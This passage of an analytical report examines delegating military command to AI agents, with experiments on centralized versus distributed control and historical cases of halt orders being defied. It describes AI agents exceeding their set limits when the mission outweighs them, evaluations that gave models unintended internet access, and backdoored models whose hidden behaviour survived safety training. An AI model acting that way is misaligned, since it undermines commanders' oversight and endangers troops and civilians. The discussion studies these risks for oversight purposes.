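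U.S. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, already assigns AI agents the same work roles as humans. According to MeriTalk (2026), it began in April with agents for a few roles, such as data engineer, and has since worked out how to fill every role in a Cyber Protection Team with agents. Ceder, a Military Times reporter, writes that a governance board decides which tasks agents may do unsupervised. In October 2026 the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said a human was still in the loop for all the work. The agent teams check in with human teams every day, and people review the output and retrain agents that need it.

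Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. He gave no details of the task, and the figure is his own. If it is even roughly right, people will struggle to check all of the agents' work. Six months is about 125 working days, so if checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a person would need more than twelve days to check two days of an agent's output. The command could add reviewers, check only a sample or let the agents work alone, and a backlog may push the governance board toward whichever option takes the least staff time.

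The Army was also about to award its first contracts under Project Griffin, for agents that detect intrusions and respond to them within limits that human operators set in advance. People would approve those limits rather than each action, which is closer to giving a commander's intent.

In the Air Force, the agents fly aircraft. Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters, and pilots have begun to practice with similar aircraft. In a training flight described by Air Force Reserve Command, an F-16 pilot and an F-15 pilot each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries while flying their own jets. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, the test pilot Greg Search (2026) compared his role in such tests to a dog handler's. He wrote in War on the Rocks that in the autonomy software's first live flight on one of these aircraft, the agent only had to hold an altitude and a speed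 and work out which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search overrode it with a heading the team had planned, because an unexpected turn could have caused a collision.

Despite that experience, Search does not want pilots to treat every surprise as a fault. Pilots learn that ordinary software has malfunctioned when it does something nobody programmed, but an agent may have found a good solution that the pilot hadn't thought of. Pilots who reject everything an agent does that they don't understand will lose most of the benefit of using agents. Search wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising agents across all aircraft types. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard they are for a person. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt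 more easily to a different mission in a rectangle than to the same mission in an irregular shape. The manual would state risks as probabilities and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

In Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, a panel of specialists argued that everyone sharing the airspace in a large strike must be able to trust the uncrewed aircraft to stay in their assigned blocks and behave predictably. The panel said pilots gain that trust by watching the aircraft do so repeatedly.

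Search and the panel are probably both right, but about different behavior. An agent that dodges a missile in a way no pilot would have tried affects mainly itself, but one that leaves its altitude block may hit a tanker. The more other people have planned around a behavior, the less room the agent has to depart from what they expect.

The panel also said that pilots at first demanded as much information and control as possible, then asked for less as they gained confidence. They may have learned what the aircraft could do, or they may have stopped checking. In *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) cautions that past performance and reliability are not enough to judge probabilistic systems whose outputs often cannot be explained. He proposes asking instead how well such systems fit the environment where they have to work. Repetition teaches pilots how an agent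 behaves in situations they have rehearsed, but an enemy will look for situations they have not.

Nichols, a U.S. Air Force cyber officer, goes furthest in treating agents as subordinates. His evidence is a hobby project in his basement, where he has run dozens of agents on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers can hoard it. He says they work around the clock within his intent, even when nobody can reach him, and that he learned to give agents intent by first failing at it. He also limits the tools they can use and keeps a way to shut them down.

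An AI agent whose model runs in a vendor's data center depends on a link to that data center. If the link is cut, a drone loses both its connection to headquarters and its ability to make decisions. A force that believes it has delegated decisions to its drones may therefore have centralized them in the vendor's data center. For this reason, Nichols wants units to control the models they use and run them locally.

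The rest is harder to apply to military operations. Nichols admits that nobody audits his system and that he loses only his own money when it fails. A bad purchase does much less harm than a bad strike, and the scalpers do not jam his network. His recommendation is more cautious than his title suggests. About six officers would each spend a year commanding a unit of agents and ten people, doing intelligence and cyber work. The units would not use lethal force, and they would record every order, agent-generated task and human intervention.

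### How much the humans would still supply

Lacey predicts that people will soon do little more than give intent in the decisive opening battles of a war. He expects AI to become capable enough to run those battles faster than any staff can follow. Millions of agents would carry the commander's intent, and agents with more authority could override those below. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets lost 1,000 drones on the first target, a command agent would reassign some of the other 9,000. People would decide whether to start the war, and after that, he writes, the intent would be "the first and last order the commander gives."

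Lacey expects this intent to run to tens of thousands of pages, compared with the Army's brief paragraph, because a machine would pursue it without moral considerations unless the staff wrote those in. Human commanders have never needed a war plan to list every act they should refuse. An officer reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need ten weeks to read 20,000 pages of 300 words each. No commander could hold such a document in mind, and Lacey expects teams of people and AI to produce it together. Software would then have drafted much of what he calls the commander's intent, and no single person would have read that text in full.

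James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that the human role should grow as AI spreads. He starts from the American strategist John Boyd's description of decisions in war as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Software can observe far more than people can, but Johnson thinks machine learning cannot orient, which means making sense of observations in the light of experience, culture and politics. Machine learning extends patterns from past data, while war keeps producing situations with no precedent. People can reason from one odd fact to its most likely explanation.

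Johnson also rejects the compromise in which machines handle tactics and people keep strategy. He argues that small tactical decisions can have strategic effects, and that people under pressure tend to defer to machines, which blurs the line between the machine's prediction and the human's judgment. He adds that junior leaders would need to judge when to trust or adjust an algorithm on top of their other combat duties, and he doubts that training alone can prepare them. He expects that if generals used AI to direct tactics from afar, junior officers would also become less likely to override a machine's mistake the way the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he dismissed a false warning of an incoming missile.

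Part of Johnson's argument is dated. He was writing about narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and he described the algorithms of 2022 as static and predefined. Agents that take spoken orders and work for hours on loosely described tasks are less narrow, and Johnson allowed that general AI could complete Boyd's whole cycle without people. But a more capable model does not settle many of the questions he wanted to keep for people, such as which losses a government should accept and when it should seek peace, because they are about what a war is for.

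Lacey could agree, since he leaves the purpose to humans too. The two differ on whether people can finish stating the purpose before the fighting starts. Perhaps they can for a battle that lasts an hour. In a longer war, as Johnson stresses, aims shift as events feed back into politics. Each shift calls for a new order. In Lacey's own scenario, if losses in the Taiwan Strait became too heavy, agents might abandon operations there and look for better opportunities elsewhere, all within the commander's intent. But a president would expect to decide at the time whether to stop defending Taiwan.

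### Literal readings

In the evacuation story, the commander's 5 percent limit applied only to delays caused by leaving the planned route. An agent that followed the wording exactly could have stayed on the route at walking pace and taken three times as long without triggering the limit. The fictional vehicle counted its slower speed against the limit, as a sensible driver would, but a real one might not.

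Suppose an AI agent is patrolling an area from the air when one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but the agent might cut the corner to cover more ground. This helps if the purpose is to find things inside the area, but fails if the purpose is to watch what crosses the boundary. The agent can choose correctly only if someone has told it the purpose, as the Army already asks commanders to do for human subordinates.

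Adding rules helps less than one might expect because the rules can conflict. Twenty limits in one order make 190 pairs, and any pair might conflict in a situation nobody imagined, so the agent would have to decide which limit to follow. Lacey wants officers to master setting limits that machines cannot misinterpret, but a document as long as he expects would contain far too many pairs for a staff to check.

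### Going beyond the limits

People exceed their orders too, as some German generals did in the Second World War to pursue plans of their own. An agent can do the same without any ambition. If its training gives the purpose more weight than the limits, it will break any limit that slows the mission, as happened with the 5 percent rule.

A false picture of the situation can have a similar effect. Nichols reports that Anthropic found three of its evaluations had caused real-world incidents, after a misconfiguration gave its models internet access they had been told in their prompts they lacked. A soldier who thinks an exercise is on an empty range may notice washing hanging on a line and stop. Whether an agent would stop depends on how much weight it gives to observations that contradict its instructions.

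Commanders could reduce the danger by stating which limits an agent may exceed if it reports doing so and which it may never cross. In the order for Hill 210, the boundary along the mill road belongs in the second group because it keeps two companies from shooting at each other. A captain would know this without being told. For an agent, engineers can also build the limit into something the agent does not control, such as a navigation system that refuses any destination west of the road or a network account that opens only certain machines. But a fixed barrier still applies when there is a good reason to cross it, such as when Company C has left and the enemy has taken its place.

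A U.S. national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered officials to rewrite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that such systems "respect the chain of command." Nichols reads this as an admission that agents are subordinates, because only something able to break a rule can respect one. An engineer could meet the requirement by preventing an agent from acting outside its permissions, without settling whether agents are subordinates.

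### One error in every copy

Suppose 20 vehicles receive the same order and each has a 5 percent chance of misreading it. On average, one vehicle misreads it, whether the drivers are 20 people or 20 copies of one model. With independent human drivers, the chance that at least one misreads the order is 64 percent, but the chance that ten or more do is less than one in 50 million. If the copies are identical and face the same conditions, there is a 95 percent chance that none misreads it and a 5 percent chance that all do.

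A commander might prefer the copies for carrying supplies, since most days would go perfectly. In an attack, the one day in twenty could be a disaster, particularly if the copies misread which messages count as a valid halt order. Real copies would differ somewhat because each sees a different part of the battlefield, so actual results would fall between these two cases.

An enemy could also plant such an error. Nichols cites research in which Anthropic trained models with hidden behavior that remained after later safety training. He advises using foreign models only on missions where the force could survive one hidden trigger going off.

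One advantage of shared errors is that engineers who find a flaw in one copy of a model can look for it and repair it in every other copy, whereas correcting a misunderstanding among 20 lieutenants means talking to all 20. Search makes a similar point about updating a whole fleet of aircraft. A force could also run different models in different vehicles, but it would have to test each one separately.

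### Who answers for an agent

When a subordinate fails, an army can retrain, relieve or punish that person. Nichols points out that a commander can pull an AI agent from a mission, but the agent has no career to end and no guilty mind under the law. He concludes that the share of blame a human subordinate would have carried falls on the commander who fielded the agent. This conclusion fits Army doctrine on responsibility.

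Hepworth and colleagues likewise deny that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility. They argue that human decisions, including those about design and testing, always lead up to the weapons' use. An article in The Cove on AI and targeting argues that the law still requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep harm to civilians proportionate and take precautions, and that courts can still ask what a reasonable commander would have done.

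That test works well when the commander was careless, such as by sending an untested agent into a town. It works badly when the agent does something no reasonable commander could have foreseen, and Search's account suggests that such behavior is part of what agents are for. Each person in the chain may then have acted reasonably. The commander relied on a certificate, the certifying officer relied on tests, and the tests did not include the situation that arose. Unlike a human subordinate who made the same bad choice, the agent cannot be court-martialed.

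Nichols's proposed records would help here, because investigators could see who wrote the order, which version of the model received it and which later tasks no human had written. He also wants a technical certifying officer and a lawyer in each agent unit, so more people would have a defined duty that they could fail to carry out. Armies could go further and hold the commander answerable for any harm an agent causes, whether or not it was foreseeable, as some legal systems do with the owners of dangerous animals. Commanders would then have a strong reason to restrict agents tightly, and probably to avoid using them at all when an order's purpose could be read in more than one way.

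## What tests of central and distributed control have found

Researchers cannot run the same wartime operation once under central control and once under distributed control and compare the results. To study how much to delegate to captains or AI agents, they have instead compared hierarchies with open networks in a computer game, played wargames, and scored teams of AI agents on office work.

### Seventeen analysts and a fictional plot

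ELICIT (Experimental Laboratory for the Investigation of Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust) is an online game that researchers have used in work for the U.S. Department of Defense to compare ways of organizing people. Each player joins an organization whose approach to command limits whom the player can contact and which shared web pages they can open (Alberts, 2019, *Introduction to ELICIT*).

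*Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (Leweling and Nissen, 2007) compared a hierarchy with an "edge organization," a leaderless network, using a game in which seventeen players act as intelligence analysts. They try to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, on what target, where and when. The software hands out 68 clues, four to each player, over the first ten minutes, and no player receives enough to solve the plot alone.

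In the hierarchy, a leader had four deputies with three analysts each. Each deputy's team worked on one of the four questions and could post and read clues only on its own screen, while the leader could see all the screens. In the edge organization, nobody was in charge and everyone could use every screen. In both, any player could send a clue directly to any other.

The 68 participants were mostly graduate students, and all had served in the military or government. They formed four groups, and each group played four games with different plots. Players in the edge organization submitted their answers about nine minutes earlier on average than those in the hierarchy, in games that lasted up to 65 minutes. They scored 69 out of 100 for accuracy, against 66 in the hierarchy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

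When players could also send each other "postcards" at set intervals, saying what they currently thought the plot was, the edge organization was about 14 minutes faster than the hierarchy. Without postcards, the two were about equally fast. In the hierarchy, a postcard could go only to the sender's immediate superior or subordinates. Postcards also made the answers more accurate under both arrangements. So the chain of command did little harm when people were passing on raw clues, but slowed them down when they needed to discuss what the clues meant.

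The two groups with postcards each played under both arrangements, in opposite orders, which makes their results fairly convincing. The comparison without postcards is weaker because one group, mostly PhD students, played all the edge sessions, and another, with backgrounds in special operations or intelligence, played all the hierarchy sessions. Differences between the two groups of students could have hidden an effect of the arrangement. Leweling and Nissen also analyzed 210 individual answers, but these came from only 16 sessions. Players in the same session worked from the same shared clues, so the statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results.

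The effect of switching arrangements depended on the direction. The group that moved from hierarchy to edge was about 15 minutes faster in its first session after the change, and gained about another 15 minutes in the next. The group that moved from edge to hierarchy took about 22 minutes longer and became less accurate, then recovered in the following session. This might matter to a headquarters that tries to take back control from units used to deciding for themselves. But only one group switched in each direction, and both switched between sessions rather than during a game.

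ELICIT provides less evidence about who should make decisions. Under both arrangements, every player could submit an answer and nobody had to act on the answers. The experiment mainly varied who could see what, and Leweling and Nissen acknowledged that researchers had not yet worked out how to represent decision rights in the game.

Manso (2012) also reports, in *N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT*, that human players were too unpredictable to hold an organization reliably to a chosen approach to command, so he ran the game with software agents. These give the experimenter more control, but they behave only as their programmers assume people would.

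*Reconciling hierarchy & edge organizations* (2014), a conference presentation, summarized earlier research as finding that edge organizations were generally more agile, yet noted that military organizations were still "stubbornly hierarchical". Habit may explain some of that, but an army also has to divide up scarce missiles, protect its crews from each other's fire and answer for the people it kills. ELICIT players did not have to do any of these things.

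### The Mosaic Warfare games

Wargames at least test a force against an enemy. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) used three wargames in *Mosaic Warfare*, a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), to assess a proposal for breaking up large, multipurpose units into smaller ones. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers, or one crewed fighter might direct a group of drones and missiles. Commanders would combine these smaller units for a task and recombine them during the operation.

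Because a staff could not keep track of so many possible combinations, Clark and colleagues proposed "human command and machine control," in which people command and software helps them assign tasks to the available forces. They expected jamming to prevent a theater headquarters from seeing and directing everything, so they wanted to move away from centralized decision-making at that level. Each commander would still use software to direct many units, which resembles central AI on a smaller scale.

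According to OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019), the games were held because new technology gives no advantage unless ways of using it develop at a similar pace. Some teams had a Mosaic force and others a traditional one, and all fought a "Red" opponent. Clark and colleagues compared how complex the teams' operations were, how many independent actions they carried out, how long their planning cells took, how many losses they suffered and whether they achieved superiority over Red.

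These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of command style because the Mosaic teams had different units as well as a different way of directing them. To separate the two effects, the designers would have needed another team that directed the Mosaic units with an ordinary staff.

Some of the measures also favor the proposal. Clark and colleagues wanted forces to present the enemy with many problems quickly, and a force made of many small pieces is almost certain to score well on complexity. Losses and superiority over Red are fairer measures because a traditional force could do better than the proposed one on them.

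The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) originated the Mosaic concept and sponsored the study, and Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office that announced the concept. The project team also used wargames to develop the concept, so the games were not purely a test of it. Clark and colleagues suggested that the military begin with an experimental force to find out whether the concept is practical, which seems reasonable given this kind of evidence.

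### When a team of AI agents beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) ran a much more tightly controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, though on tasks much further from war. They tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, first as single agents and then in teams.

In a centralized team, an orchestrator agent divides up the work, checks what the other agents produce and combines it. In a decentralized team, the members debate until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets its members talk to each other. Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions and about the same total computing budget, so a team could not outperform the others just by doing more work.

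The table shows the average percentage of tasks that each arrangement completed.

| Task | Single agent | Centralized team | Decentralized team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 61 | 55 |
| Office work with many software tools | 63 | 62 | 66 | 56 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Fixing faults in software | 52 | 51 | 49 | 44 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 33 | 17 |

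On a sixth set of tasks, administering computers by typing commands, the centralized team completed 28 percent, compared with 34 percent for a single agent and 35 percent for independent agents. Hybrid teams completed 60 percent of the finance tasks, nearly as many as the others, and 35 percent of the Minecraft tasks, the most of any team. But they needed about six times as many steps as a single agent.

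Across all six sets of tasks, decentralized teams completed 48 percent, single agents 47 percent, centralized teams 46 percent and independent agents 37 percent. The first three were nearly tied overall, but their relative performance varied widely by task. In finance, a centralized team did 81 percent better than a single agent, and in Minecraft it did 50 percent worse.

The agents' transcripts help explain this. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory. In finance, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed a merger's effect on operations. These jobs hardly depended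 on each other, and the orchestrator could combine the results at the end.

Military tasks vary in the same way. Searching four valleys is like the financial analysis because what happens in one valley rarely changes how to search the next. Timing the raid on the missile factory is more like crafting the wall because each step depends on the one before it. A raid needs many aircraft, but the results suggest that a single planner should probably work out the sequence.

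Teams of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45 percent of the tasks, because there was less to gain and coordinating took just as much work. This is the best-supported pattern in the study, although the office tasks are a small exception. The study used models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models released since then should pass 45 percent on more kinds of work, which weakens the case for teams.

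Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in web searches. Centralized teams did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one. This might be relevant to an army that puts its best people at headquarters, but the result comes from one kind of task, and web search involves no decision comparable to committing a general reserve.

The study's formula picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the combinations of model and task held back for testing. It was much worse at predicting how often a team would succeed, especially on an unfamiliar kind of task. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per combination, so their results are typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

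Two features of the design make the results hard to apply to military units. First, all the agents could look up the same information, so none had the local knowledge that favors delegation in the formula for the drone patrol. ELICIT is closer to a battlefield in this respect, since each player starts with different clues. Second, the agents shared a fixed computing budget, so adding one left less for the others. Drones that each carry their own computer would not have to share, although they would still spend time on messages.

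### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues estimated that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in groups of independent agents, compared with a single agent. The factor was 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. This seems to be a strong reason to have someone in the center check the work.

These figures estimate, from the agents' transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The measure is hard to interpret, because independent agents exchanged no messages and, by the study's own count, had no coordination failures. It also did not predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. Independent agents failed 63 percent of their tasks, compared with 53 percent for single agents, or about 1.2 times as often. Centralized teams failed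 about as often as single agents.

Single agents failed to take account of something already established in 16 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent in centralized teams, 11 percent in decentralized teams and 24 percent among independent agents. Checking by either an orchestrator or other team members therefore helped. Misunderstandings between agents affected 2 percent of cases in centralized teams, 3 percent in decentralized teams and 12 percent in hybrid teams, whose members took direction from an orchestrator and also exchanged messages with each other.

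An orchestrator can also spread its own mistakes. If it misunderstands the goal, it will divide up the wrong job and may reject correct work that doesn't match its misunderstanding. None of the six sets of tasks includes an opponent who tries to cause such mistakes, for example by sending the orchestrator false reports.

### A staff exercise, and agents without a link

A test at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College came closer to military work. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes two teams of students doing mission analysis, the stage of planning in which a staff works out what its orders require, what forces it has and what the enemy may do. Fourteen students working largely by hand needed about five hours, or about 70 person-hours. Two students with AI agents needed two hours, including one to set up the agents, or four person-hours in total.

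The article rates the AI team's briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human staff's, or 90 percent excluding slides that relied heavily on maps and other graphics. The agents wrote clearer mission statements but could not draw, and they left out risk assessments because their instructions had gaps. This was one trial, nobody carried out either team's plan, and the article mentions no independent graders. The trial also compared a large staff with a small one, not central control with delegation. Planning with fewer people could help a general direct more units or give a captain something like a staff.

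A more direct test of mission command would give agents a commander's intent, cut their links, change the situation, and see what they did. The closest arrangement Kim and colleagues tried was the independent agents, which could not consult each other. These agents did worse than a single agent on four of the six sets of tasks, but far better in finance. However, they had no links from the start, and their tasks came with no wider purpose to guide them if the instructions stopped fitting the situation.

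*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) includes a fictional account of how units with AI might cope with jamming. An Army major loses communications during an attack, and planning software offers several new plans. The software predicts that copies in other units will also rank the first plan highly, so all the units could choose it without communicating. The second plan could achieve more, but a battalion far to the west probably doesn't have it as an option. Another officer gets a short message through to that battalion, and the major chooses the second plan.

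The idea updates Moltke's hope that officers with the same training would predict each other's actions. A real test would give each unit's software different and incomplete reports, cut communications, and count how often all the units settled on the same plan. Each unit would have to be very reliable, because if each of eight units independently had a 90 percent chance of choosing the common plan, all eight would choose it only 43 percent of the time. Testers could then change the commander's purpose during the blackout. The software might infer a change in the enemy's position from its sensors, but it could not infer a change in purpose that way.

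### What a better test would record

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether they would work for AI agents. They concluded that testers can follow every established procedure and still learn too little about how the agents will behave in service. An agent that keeps a memory will have changed a few weeks later, even if nobody has updated it. An agent may also choose new tools or bring in other agents after testers have certified it.

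Testing an agent by itself also misses its effects on the headquarters that uses it. Richard and colleagues point out that introducing agents changes who decides what, who exchanges information with whom, and who knows what. People and machines together may then perform better or worse even though the software is the same.

Any comparison of the four arrangements therefore has to record who made each decision, whose approval it needed, when each report reached each level, and how long the approver looked at the evidence before approving. In a trial of the attack on Hill 210, testers would note whether the battalion, the captain or the software made each decision. They would then repeat the attack with the same soldiers, drones and enemy, changing only who held the authority.

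Testers would also have to judge how the agents reached a result. A drone that destroys the right machine gun after crossing the mill road has broken a limit that protects Company C, and counting targets hit would not reveal the failure. Because agents behave differently from run to run, one successful trial is weak evidence that they will obey the limit. Even if the drones stayed on their side of the road in 200 independent runs, the true crossing rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

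Richard and colleagues think test evidence can support narrow claims about a system but not a general claim that it is safe. For example, a commander might rely on the drones to stay east of a marked road, but only with the software version tested and in conditions like those in the trial. They would also give test evidence an expiry date and keep monitoring the system in service, so that the decision to field it stays open to review.

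Their paper identifies whether people can supervise these systems as a problem but does not assess it. That would take experiments with human operators, who can learn how far to rely on an agent only if its performance is fairly stable. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence does not prove that the operator has control. A commander giving a halt order mainly needs to know whether the operator has that control.

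### Which results apply in combat

The finding most likely to transfer is that the right arrangement depends on how the parts of a task fit together. The ELICIT result about postcards should also carry over, at least to intelligence work, where people need to exchange interpretations as well as data.

The percentages and the near tie between centralized and decentralized teams will not carry over to war, because in the AI tests messages always arrived and nobody attacked the orchestrator. One missile could destroy a command post that coordinates four units, whereas a network of four equals would lose one member and might keep working. But an enemy could also send false messages into a debate between equals, so decentralized teams have weaknesses that the tests did not cover.

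The experiments also offer almost no evidence about how well teams stop when ordered to. An ELICIT game ended when everyone had answered or the moderator called time, and the players had no reason to carry on. Researchers can end a test of office agents by shutting down the program. The wargames measured speed, complexity and losses, but not how long a team would take to call off an attack. Researchers could test this in any of the three settings by sending a stop message at a random moment, with some communication links cut, and counting the actions that followed.

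## How attacks under way have been stopped, or not

Few experiments have tested halt orders, so the cases below come from wars. In some, subordinates who were free to use their own judgment started attacks that their superiors did not want, or kept fighting after an order to stop. In others, headquarters with working communications called off air strikes at a late stage. In 1918 the crews of a fleet stopped an attack by refusing to take part in it.

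These cases were chosen because someone tried to stop an attack, or had good reason to, and left a record of what happened, so they cannot show how often halt orders fail. Historians seldom write much about attacks that headquarters ended on time, so defiance is almost certainly overrepresented. Some of the most vivid accounts also come from the officers who disobeyed.

### Spicheren, 1870

In August 1870 Helmuth von Moltke hoped to trap a French army near the river Saar. One German army would hold it from the front while another struck its left flank and a third closed toward its rear. Moltke needed a few more days because troops were still marching up. On 6 August Georg von Kameke, who commanded a single division, reached the river at Saarbrücken and concluded that the French on the heights beyond were leaving. He asked his corps commander whether he could cross and take the high ground,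 and was told to use his own judgment.

Kameke attacked around noon and ran into a French corps of 29,000 men. Nearby commanders, including some from a different army, heard the guns and marched toward them, until about 37,000 Germans from three corps had joined the battle. By evening the French were withdrawing. The Germans had lost about 4,900 men and the French about 4,100, and the army that Moltke wanted to trap was moving out of reach.

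Moltke did not try to stop the battle. He was in Mainz, nearly 80 miles away, and once the fighting was under way a halt would have left Kameke's outnumbered division alone in front of the French. Each officer who brought reinforcements had good reason to help a neighbor in trouble. The French generals mostly waited for instructions, and several of their divisions, only a few hours' march away, arrived too late to matter. The Prussian officers' habit of joining a fight without waiting for orders spoiled Moltke's plan, but it probably also saved Kameke's division. Moltke later wrote that strategy adapts itself to a victory on the battlefield, and Kameke became Prussia's war minister in 1873.

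### Stallupönen, 1914

One of Kameke's brigade commanders, Bruno von François, died leading his men up the heights at Spicheren. In August 1914 his son Hermann commanded a corps in East Prussia as two Russian armies advanced on the province. The German army commander, Maximilian von Prittwitz, wanted to wait for the Russians near Gumbinnen. Hermann did not want to give up any Prussian soil and took his corps about fifteen miles farther east, to Stallupönen.

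On 17 August Prittwitz learned that François was fighting there and ordered him to withdraw. François received the order during the battle and, in the usual telling, replied that he would break off when he had defeated the Russians. His 18,000 men then struck the flank of a much larger Russian force and took more than 4,000 prisoners, at a cost of about 1,500 casualties. He withdrew toward Gumbinnen that night, about half a day later than Prittwitz had wanted.

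The victory convinced François that he could beat the Russians, and he pressed Prittwitz to attack instead of waiting. Prittwitz agreed, and on 20 August a hasty German attack at Gumbinnen failed with the loss of more than 14,000 men. Prittwitz talked of retreating behind the Vistula, and the high command replaced him. François kept his corps, and later that month he disregarded another order, this time from Erich Ludendorff, which helped to encircle a Russian army at Tannenberg.

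### Guderian's two halt orders, 1940

Heinz Guderian's tank corps crossed the Meuse at Sedan on 13 May 1940 and drove west so fast that the infantry fell far behind. Hitler and Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded the army group, feared a French counterattack from the south. On 17 May Guderian's immediate superior, Ewald von Kleist, flew to meet him, berated him for going beyond his orders and told him to stop. Guderian asked to be relieved of his command, and Kleist agreed.

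Rundstedt sent another general, Wilhelm List, to settle the quarrel. By Guderian's account, List told him that the army's high command had ordered the halt and that he had to obey it, but that he could carry out a "reconnaissance in force" as long as his headquarters stayed where it was. Guderian left his headquarters in place and sent much of his corps forward as the reconnaissance. He also had a telephone wire laid to his forward command post so that he could give orders without using the radio, which the high command's listening units might overhear. A headquarters watching live drone video would have quickly seen how much of the corps was advancing. The high command soon restored his freedom of movement, and on 20 May his tanks reached the Channel coast, about 100 miles from where Kleist had tried to stop him.

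On 24 May 1940 Guderian's tanks were about a dozen miles from Dunkirk, where the British army was retreating to the sea. Rundstedt had already paused to let his forces close up. Hitler visited him that day, approved the pause and ordered the tanks to stay behind a line of canals. Walther von Brauchitsch, the head of the army, and his chief of staff, Franz Halder, wanted to press on. That night Halder sent a message permitting an advance, but Rundstedt's headquarters did not pass it down.

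Guderian wrote that the halt order left him speechless, but he obeyed it. The main exception was an SS regiment under his command, which crossed the canal to take a hill that overlooked its position. Guderian approved the move afterwards. Hitler lifted the order on 26 May. By 4 June Allied ships had evacuated about 338,000 soldiers, whose escape was helped by stubborn defenders on land and fighter pilots as well as by the halt.

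### The Kwantung Army, 1931

The Kwantung Army was the Japanese force that guarded Japan's railway and leased territory in Manchuria, in northeastern China. Some of its staff officers wanted to seize the whole region. On the night of 18 September 1931 they arranged a small explosion beside the railway near Mukden and blamed it on Chinese soldiers as a pretext to attack the city's garrison.

Officials in Tokyo had heard rumors of a plot and had sent a general, Tatekawa Yoshitsugu, to restrain the army. He reached Mukden that evening, went to a restaurant with his hosts, and had not delivered his message when the shooting started. He seems to have sympathized with the plotters.

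The next day the cabinet decided that the fighting should not expand, and the war ministry and general staff telegraphed this to the Kwantung Army's commander, Honjō Shigeru. The message arrived, but it left Honjō to judge what counted as expansion. His staff argued that Japanese residents in other towns were in danger, and on 21 September he sent troops to Jilin, well beyond the original fighting. On the same day the Japanese commander in Korea sent troops over the border to help, without the emperor's required approval. A day later the cabinet agreed to pay for their deployment.

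In late November the Kwantung Army began to advance on Jinzhou, in the southwest. This time the chief of the general staff used authority delegated by the emperor to order the troops back east of the Liao river, and they withdrew after repeated orders. The cabinet fell in December, its successor did not hold the army back, and the Japanese had taken Jinzhou by early January 1932.

### Why some of these orders held

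François, Guderian and Honjō all received their halt orders, so broken communications cannot explain why they defied them. Guderian and the Kwantung Army each defied one order and obeyed another within weeks, which makes the orders worth comparing.

| Halt order | Who stood behind it | Room for interpretation | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|---|
| François, August 1914 | The army commander | Little | Fought until evening, then withdrew |
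| Kwantung Army, September 1931 | The cabinet and general staff | What counts as expanding the fighting | Kept advancing |
| Kwantung Army, November 1931 | The general staff, with the emperor's authority | Little: return east of a river | Pulled back after repeated orders |
| Guderian, 17 May 1940 | The army high command | "Reconnaissance in force" | Kept advancing |
| Guderian, 24 May 1940 | Hitler in person | Little: stay behind the canals | Stopped for two days, with a small exception |

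Honjō's staff and Guderian used exceptions and vague wording in their orders to keep advancing. They stopped when the highest authority in the state named a line on the map. François had a clear order to stop and still finished his battle, probably because he expected to win it and thought little of Prittwitz. Guderian may also have obeyed because, by 24 May, his tank units were worn down and Rundstedt, who had allowed the "reconnaissance" a week earlier, now wanted a halt himself.

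German and Japanese officers could also see that superiors tended to forgive disobedience that ended in victory, so a commander who was confident of winning had little to fear from ignoring an order to stop. Guderian rose to colonel general two months after he evaded Kleist's order. Itagaki Seishirō, one of the planners of the explosion at Mukden, became war minister in 1938.

### Strikes called back

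In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, U.S. forces prepared to strike three sites in Iran. President Donald Trump said he asked how many people would die and that a general told him 150. Fortune (2019) quotes him as saying he didn't think this was proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He wrote on Twitter that he had stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due.

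Accounts differ on how far the operation against Iran had gone. WABE's *Trump Says Strike On Iran Was 'Cocked And Loaded'* relays a New York Times account that planes were in the air and ships in position, but no missiles had been fired. DW reported that Trump then told NBC that no planes were up and that he had not given final approval.

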